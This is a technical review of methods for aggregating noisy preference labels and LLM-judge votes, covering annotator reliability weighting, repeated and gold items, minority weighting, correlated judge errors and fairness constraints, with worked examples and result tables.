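An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries of their confusion matrix. This summary is questionable because someone who votes correctly on every untied pair but never declares a tie scores only (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

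In the third step, RGPO excludes tie votes and adds up the reliability scores on each side. The agreement is s = 1 − H, where H = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy and P is one side's share of the total. The training weight is (tanh(s) + 1)/2. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split 0.59 and a two-to-two split 0.50. These weights differ less than the description of the method suggests, although the paper also mentions normalizing them to between 0 and 1, which could spread them further apart.

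Huang and colleagues used two data sets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each from 227 annotators, or about 184 labels per person. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each label's position in the list as an annotator, assigning all first labels to "annotator 0", all second labels to "annotator 1", and so on up to six.

The RGPO experiments used two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained by DPO and two variants of it. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, and IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models, without and with RGPO. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

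| Data and model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | DPO | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3* | 43.7 → 46.6* |
| | SimPO | 52.6 → 53.3 | 60.5 → 63.3* | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| | IPO | 43.1 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen | DPO | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| | SimPO | 69.1 → 85.4* | 73.1 → 80.1* | 82.8 → 85.2* |
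| | IPO | 57.9 → 59.1 | 54.6 → 55.8* | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | DPO | 29.0 → 29.4 | 28.8 → 31.8* | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| | SimPO | 12.3 → 25.6* | 28.6 → 40.3* | 6.1 → 26.1* |
| | IPO | 31.3 → 32.6 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | DPO | 40.3 → 39.8 | 44.3 → 46.4* | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| | SimPO | 23.3 → 31.4* | 31.0 → 38.5* | 56.7 → 64.9* |
| | IPO | 40.6 → 40.0 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

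RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them significantly. Ten of those 15 are for SimPO, where the average gain was 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for DPO and IPO. The four declines, all about one point or less, could easily be due to chance, as could many of the gains.

Some of the largest gains only reverse losses caused by preference training. Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any preference training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut this to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back to 26.1%, still below the starting point.

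Most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of labels. For Llama trained by DPO on MultiPref, the new labels alone account for 1.9 of the 2.75 points gained on the length-adjusted score, while the weights alone add only 0.2.

The main change in the labels is that many more comparisons count as ties. The share rises from 12% under an equal-weight vote to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues interpret these as ambiguous pairs that a simple vote forces into one class or the other. The fitted "tie" class may represent disagreement between annotators. Suppose that when one response is better, annotators choose it 80% of the time and split their errors evenly between a tie and the other response. When the responses are equally good, they choose A 40% of the time, a tie 20% and B 40%. Two votes for A and two for B are then four times as likely if the responses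 are equally good as if one is better, although nobody voted for a tie.

Dropping the extra ties leaves about 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons to train on, which also explains why training took about 19% less time. The gain may come from estimating reliability or just from discarding close calls. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than discarding labels that annotators had marked as uncertain, but that filter removed only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would discard as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing them by vote margin alone.

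The experiments have no one-coin baseline, so they don't show that a full confusion matrix, with six numbers per annotator, works better than a model with one or three. The reliability scores give some reason to doubt that it does. Most scores on MultiPref fall between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues attribute a tail below 0.4 to annotators with very few labels, for whom a full matrix without a prior is least reliable.

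The labels in MultiPref aren't symmetric either. A won 68% of the comparisons that the equal-weight vote decided, far too many for chance. Either the letters weren't assigned at random or annotators strongly favored one position. In both cases, a one-coin model should at least estimate the class shares instead of assuming they are equal.

The HelpSteer2 scores are harder to interpret. They range from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions, and each position has thousands of labels, so the differences are not sampling error. Huang and colleagues take them as evidence that positions capture real variation in labeling, but they might instead reflect how the publisher ordered the labels. Either way, a position's score doesn't measure any person's reliability.

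### Checking annotators at the source

Better labels would reduce the need for all these corrections. The standard check on annotators is to have an expert relabel some of their work, but two careful people can disagree about which response is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how much this disagreement weakens the check. In their model, an annotator considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. MACE treats effort the same way, but it assumes each item has one correct answer, whereas here a careful answer follows the preferences of the population. If the coin is fair, this is also a flip model, in which the careful answer is reversed with probability ε = (1 − η)/2.

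An annotator agrees with the expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully and c measures how strongly both lean toward the same response. If each would choose that response 75% of the time, c is 0.25. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert on 62.5% of pairs, and one who is careful on four pairs out of five agrees on 60%. A test that passes 80% of fully careful annotators and only 5% of the less careful ones needs about 2,400 checked labels. On clear pairs, where each would choose the favored response 95% of the time, it needs about 120.

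Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of labels any test would need, even with access to the true preferences. On three of the four data sets they examined, a reasonable error rate required 100 to 500 labels per annotator. A company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead.

One proposed test shows annotators some comparisons twice. An annotator who chooses at random repeats the same choice half the time. If a careful annotator does so 95% of the time, the two groups in the example would repeat their choices on 95% and 86% of the repeated pairs, and about 70 repeats would be enough to tell the groups apart. Ambiguous pairs don't weaken the test as long as each person has a stable opinion. However, someone who always chooses the first response would get a perfect score. Reversing the order the second time would catch that habit,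 but not a habit of choosing the longer response.

Gold items are another option. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold items should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary items. They use an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, which experts can then check. On most of the six data sets, the reward model agreed with the human labels on over 90% of the pairs it was most certain about.

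An experiment with 90 paid annotators compared realistic test items with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Passing the realistic items was a better sign of accuracy on the remaining questions. These items should catch people who don't read the responses, but an annotator with a low β could pass most of them and still be poor at judging responses that are close in quality.

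If a bonus depends on passing a fixed threshold, annotators have an incentive to do just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that paying in proportion to the measured score works better as the number n of checked labels grows. The company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks like 1/n with proportional pay, compared with 1/√(n log n) with a single bonus.

### Is there one true preference?

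All of these models assume that a comparison has a correct answer or at least reflects a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether even the preference is stable in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar content twice. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 17% of ratings on pairs with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points.

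Ghafouri and colleagues read 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM content. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot, which can change with what the person notices. These attributions are judgments and cover only the inconsistent ratings. But they suggest that repeating an item measures more than effort, since a careful person with no settled view may also rate it differently the second time.

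Inconsistency also didn't average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A weight based on consistency would therefore favor strict raters even if they were no more careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model.

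Even if each person's preferences are stable, a single reward function may not fit everyone's preferences combined. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyze such cycles in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To fit the votes, a reward model would have to score A log 2 higher than B, B log 2 higher than C, and C log 2 higher than A, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit scores all three equally. A one-coin model would estimate that each person is 67% accurate, although none of them made a mistake.

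A more detailed reward model doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes more responses can fit real differences better but also exposes more cycles. In their experiments, a moderately detailed representation often did best.

### What a reliability weight does to a minority

Suppose 70% of annotators hold one view and 30% the opposite view on a contested topic that makes up a fifth of the comparisons. Everyone follows their own view 90% of the time, and on the other comparisons everyone is 90% accurate. A one-coin model fitted to these labels will tend to treat the majority view as the truth. It then estimates an accuracy of 90% for the majority and

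0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

for the minority. Their voting weights are 2.20 and 1.05. If seven majority annotators face three from the minority, the minority's share of the vote falls from 30% to 17%, and the model reports the majority answer with a probability above 99.99%. The lower weight also applies to all the other comparisons, on which the minority is just as accurate.

Whether this is a correction or a distortion depends on why the annotators were asked. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles they might have.

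Preference labels might extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their early InstructGPT model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with the researchers' own judgments. For this purpose, dissent from the designers' standard is an error, and giving it less weight is reasonable. But a weight estimated from agreement among annotators doesn't measure closeness to the designers. If the designers side with a 30% minority of annotators, the weights make the labels worse. Designers who want this kind of annotation should estimate accuracy on gold items they have labeled themselves.

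Annotators might instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a response contains a false statement. Weighting annotators by reliability then has its usual justification, provided that their errors are independent. Dissent can still be informative when a minority knows something the majority doesn't. Coyne gives the example of harms that only the people affected can anticipate. A single accuracy per annotator would discount these people on the questions where they know most, so the model needs separate accuracies by topic and some trusted evidence about who is right.

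The labels might also be meant to measure what the community thinks. In the example, the correct answer is then that 30% disagree, and a method that reduces this to 17%, or to a single label, is wrong. Representative sampling matters more here than agreement. It still makes sense to use repeated items or questions with obvious answers to find and remove people who answer at random, because their votes don't reflect anyone's opinion.

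In the third role, annotators have authority because they represent the public, as legislators do, not because they are likely to be correct. Weighting their votes by reliability takes away part of a person's vote for disagreeing. The 30% may still lose a majority vote on the contested topic, but they should keep their full votes on everything else, where they may sometimes be in the majority. Coyne adds that annotators have this authority only if a random or representative process selected them and the developer agreed to be bound by the result, which is rarely true of hired crowds.

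Coyne recommends separating the questions within an annotation task and handling each according to its purpose. Annotators could give separate labels for factual accuracy, conformity with the company's style guide, and acceptability on a contested moral issue. A reliability model could then weight the accuracy labels, gold items from the designers could calibrate the style labels, and the moral labels could be kept as a full distribution of votes.

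## Reference labels and panels of model judges used to evaluate AI systems

Developers also evaluate AI systems by comparing their answers with aggregated reference labels from crowd workers, experts or a panel of language models, and reporting the share that match. If a reference label is wrong, a system can lose credit for a correct answer or get credit for an incorrect one.

### Errors in the answer key

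Suppose a task has two classes, a system is right on a share a of the items, and the reference labels are right on a share r. If their errors are independent, the system matches the reference as often as two workers with these accuracies would agree:

score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If r = 0.9, which is about what three 80% accurate workers achieve by majority vote, a system that is 95% accurate scores 86%, one that is 90% accurate scores 82%, and a perfect one scores 90%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the first two shrinks from five points to four. As with flipped preference labels, anyone who knows r can recover the true accuracy, which for the first system is (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.95. But detecting the smaller gap takes about 690 items instead of 440, by the earlier formula for comparing two models on the same items.

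Independence is doubtful if the system learned from the same kind of workers who wrote the key. Let x be the share of items on which the system and the reference are both wrong. The score is then

a + r − 1 + 2x,

or 0.80 + 2x for the 90% system. With independent errors x is 1%. Once x exceeds 3%, this system scores above 86% and overtakes the better one, so only three in ten of its errors have to coincide with errors in the key. If eight in ten do, it scores 96%, ten points ahead of a system that is really five points more accurate. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

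*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) used the majority vote of eleven language models as a substitute for missing true labels. On 1,000 news items with four topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels most often (91.3%) but came tenth out of eleven in agreement with the majority. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with the majority most often (97.4%) but matched the human labels on only 86.2% of items. Grok and the majority must therefore have given the same wrong label to at least 11% of the items, whereas independent errors would produce about 0.6%. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, and Grok's own vote counts toward the majority, but neither seems likely to explain a difference this large.

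The models' agreement was well above the level that de-Marcos and his coauthors treat as strong reliability, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem. On their other three data sets, however, the majority vote came within three points of the best single model.

Highly accurate labels can still bias researchers' estimate of an effect, such as the effect of answer length on quality. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that even labels with 95% accuracy can do this if their errors are related to the variables in question.

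### Why model judges make the same mistakes

People's habits differ and partly cancel, while the overlap in language models' training makes their habits more likely to point the same way.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed people and eight leading language models pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When people had a preference, they chose the version labeled A 51% of the time. Six of the eight models leaned toward version B, even after the analysis accounted for the advertisement's position. When the researchers swapped the two versions, even the most consistent model failed to adjust its answer on 24% of comparisons.

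Empty phrases can also fool many judges at once. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel on wrong answers that used the phrase "Thought process:" to trick the judges. The majority accepted 67% of these answers as correct, although the judges could see the right answer.

Such errors inflate confidence because a model that assumes independence counts each one several times. Suppose three judges with 80% accuracy always give the same answer, and a fourth, independent judge with 90% accuracy disagrees. With two equally common classes, the independence assumption gives odds of 4³ to 9 in favor of the three, or a probability of 88%. But their three votes are one piece of evidence, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

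That calculation uses the judges' true accuracies. A reliability model that has to estimate them does worse because it gives extra weight to judges who share a bias, as with the workers who copied each other.

### Modeling pairs of judges

One remedy is to give every pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes move together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* does this with a model from the physics of magnets. If J_j is 1 when judge j votes for class 1 and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes on an item of class y is proportional to

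exp( Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k ).

The h terms describe each judge's tendency to vote for class 1, which depends on the true class. A positive W_jk means that judges j and k both vote for class 1 more often than they would if they voted independently. An approximate version of EM estimates these parameters without known answers.

If the W terms are the same for both classes, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the result is again a weighted vote, but its weights and threshold account for the dependence. If they differ between classes, the level of agreement is also evidence about the class. For example, judges might each vote "toxic" half the time on every kind of comment, but nearly all vote the same way when the comment is toxic. A single judge's vote is then uninformative, but a lopsided vote in either direction is a sign of toxicity.

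The paper shows the danger of ignoring dependence using an example with three judges, two of which usually vote together. For one pattern of votes, the true probability of class 1 is 3.8%, but a method that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even with the correct error rates for every judge. The example is extreme because that pattern occurs on only about one item in 400 and the two similar judges are usually wrong. Over all patterns, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

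The gains were larger in tests with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Same W for both classes | Separate W for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The toxicity reference labels are themselves majority votes. On half of those comments, more than a quarter of the human annotators disagreed with the label or came close to disagreeing, so some of the remaining error may come from incorrect reference labels.

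This method needs many items, though they don't need known answers. The results above used between 1,000 and 3,000. With six judges, the fullest model has 43 parameters and the independent model has 13. With twenty judges, they would have 421 and 41. The paper recommends starting with the independent model, adding links between judges only if their votes remain correlated, and using a small labeled set to check for overfitting.

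### Separating quality from a shared bias

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, assumes that a few hidden factors affect many judges at once. One of these factors is the quality of the response, and the others are confounders such as its length. EBCC's subtypes serve a similar purpose for class labels. CARE works in four steps:

1. Compute the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry near zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
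2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a simple pattern that runs through the whole panel, for the hidden factors.
3. Extract the factors from the second part, and decide which one is quality.
4. Score each item on the quality factor.

CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD uses only pairwise relations and treats the strongest factor as quality. CARE-Tensor uses the sparse part to find three groups of judges whose errors are roughly independent, then decomposes the three-way pattern of their scores, much as the spectral initialization for Dawid–Skene does. Its basic form distinguishes four kinds of item, good or bad, each with or without the confounder.

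CARE-SVD had the smallest error on each of six data sets with numerical ratings, on average 17% lower than simple averaging. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction, is relative to majority vote on one data set. Relative to simple averaging on the same data set, the reduction is 9%.

The results on two-class tasks are more mixed (accuracy in percent):

| Data set | Average | Dawid–Skene | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
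|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better response | 72.6 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 71.7 | 54.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

Dawid–Skene falls about 17 points below the plain average on both PKU sets. This could be because its full confusion matrix fits an error the judges share, or because it started from a bad point. MACE does well on the same votes. CARE-Tensor beats the average on all six sets, but CARE-SVD is worse than the average on three. Without known answers, a user could not tell which version to trust.

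Step 3 is the weak point. If length affects the judges' scores more than quality does, the strongest factor is length, and CARE-SVD will treat it as quality. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor. Their panels had 11 to 20 judges, all fairly small models, so the gains might differ for a panel of three or for stronger judges.

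### Changing the answers on purpose

*VoirDire* proves that scores alone can't always show which factor is quality. Suppose ten judges score responses by quality and ten by length, and the two are unrelated. The judges in each group agree with each other, but the scores don't show which group is scoring quality. If someone pads the responses without improving them, though, only the scores from the judges who go by length will change.

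VoirDire turns this test into an aggregation method:

1. Change the length, formatting or position of some responses in ways that should leave their quality the same.
2. Have the same judges score both versions, and record the vector Δ of changes in their scores.
3. Average the products ΔΔᵀ into a matrix G, which shows which judges react and which react together.
4. Shrink the part of every score vector x that lies in the sensitive directions, by replacing x with x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and α is between 0 and 1.
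5. Choose judge weights that make the combined score vary a lot between items but little between the two versions of a response.

If there is one judge from each group and padding adds one point to only the second judge's score, step 4 multiplies the second judge's scores by 1 − α and leaves the first judge's unchanged.

VoirDire had the best result on 11 of 12 data sets. On the six two-class tasks, the accuracies in percent were:

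| Data set | Majority vote | Average | Better version of CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 64.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 65.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| CivilComments | 70.2 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| MT-Bench | 60.0 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
| LIAR2 | 67.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 68.6 |

On MT-Bench and LIAR2, a simple vote or average beats both versions of CARE and is within about one point of VoirDire, so the more complex methods help little there.

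That work includes having the judges score 32 pairs of responses for each kind of change, although eight pairs gave most of the benefit for numerical ratings. VoirDire also uses a validation set with known answers to choose the changes and the settings. Majority vote and averaging don't need one, so some of VoirDire's lead may come from the extra information. The changes must also not affect the quality of the responses, which is hard to guarantee. If a shorter version omits something useful, the method will treat a justified drop in the scores as bias.

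### When more judges add little

Ai and colleagues also combined their eight judges by majority vote and measured how often the result matched the human answer. The table gives accuracies in percent, with and without a label that marks the advertisement as sponsored:

| Method | Sponsored label | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| Majority of eight judges | 47.9 | 50.4 |
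| Small model trained on human answers | 50.5 | 55.8 |

The vote is no better than the best judge. With the sponsored label, the judges are right 46% of the time on average. If their errors were independent and split evenly between the two wrong answers, a vote of eight judges would be right about 62% of the time.

Shared bias may not explain the whole shortfall. Each question about each pair has only one human answer, so if that person has an unusual opinion, all the judges will be marked wrong. But the small trained model shows that the human answers contain a pattern that the panel misses.

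The judges' average agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, is only about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa doesn't measure whether their errors are independent, so a panel whose judges often disagree can still gain little from voting.

When a panel's vote can't be improved, it may help to identify which decisions to check. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) score each panel decision for risk without known answers. The score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' responses predict, and when changes in answer order or instructions affect the verdict. On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. The error rate was still 19.5% in the half of the decisions with the lowest scores, compared with 22.2% in the half with the lowest uncertainty under the Dawid–Skene model.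 In the half with the highest scores, the majority was wrong about 49% of the time, so people might as well decide those cases from scratch.

### Group differences in aggregated labels

Shared errors can also fall more heavily on some groups than others. Suppose half of all comments are toxic, whether or not they mention a minority group. Workers are 80% accurate on comments that don't mention the group. On comments that do, they flag 90% of the toxic ones, but also 40% or 60% of the harmless ones. The table shows how many percentage points more often majority vote flags comments that mention the group:

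| Workers per comment | Workers flag 40% of harmless comments | Workers flag 60% of harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 15 | 34 |
| 11 | 12 | 38 |

The true gap is zero. More votes eventually shrink the false gap if workers label the harmless comments correctly more often than not, although three votes give a slightly larger gap than one, but every extra vote widens it if workers are usually wrong.

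In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove that, with enough competent workers, the demographic parity gap in the aggregated labels approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast. For small crowds, they prove only an upper limit on the gap, which can grow with the number of workers when their biases point the same way. They also report that majority vote amplified bias in a simulation with fewer than 15 workers. This is weak evidence because the simulation's classes are balanced and its workers are equally accurate on both classes, so an odd number of votes should produce no gap on average.

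Their algorithm, FairCrowd, limits the gap directly by applying a different threshold for each group to the class probabilities from any aggregation method. With two groups of equal size, the thresholds are ½ + β and ½ − β, where β is just large enough to bring the gap within the chosen limit. Three votes can produce only four vote shares, so many items may fall exactly on a threshold, and FairCrowd assigns those at random in the proportion it needs. It also has to spread out the probabilities close to 1 that overconfident models such as Dawid–Skene produce, because they leave too little room for adjustment.

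In tests on predictions of reoffending and on online comments, FairCrowd generally kept the gap within the limit and lost less accuracy than a method that flips labels without using the probabilities. On one set of toxic comments, plain majority vote was a better starting point than confusion matrices estimated from the true labels. Singer and colleagues attribute this to workers who were reliable but labeled few comments each.

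Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive labels across groups, is a questionable goal for an answer key, although it is easy to check without true labels. If 30% of the comments about one group are toxic, 20% of the rest are, and the two sets are the same size, equal rates require at least 5% of the labels to be wrong. A system that labeled every comment correctly would then score at most 95%, and a system that adjusted its labels in the same way as the answer key could score higher.
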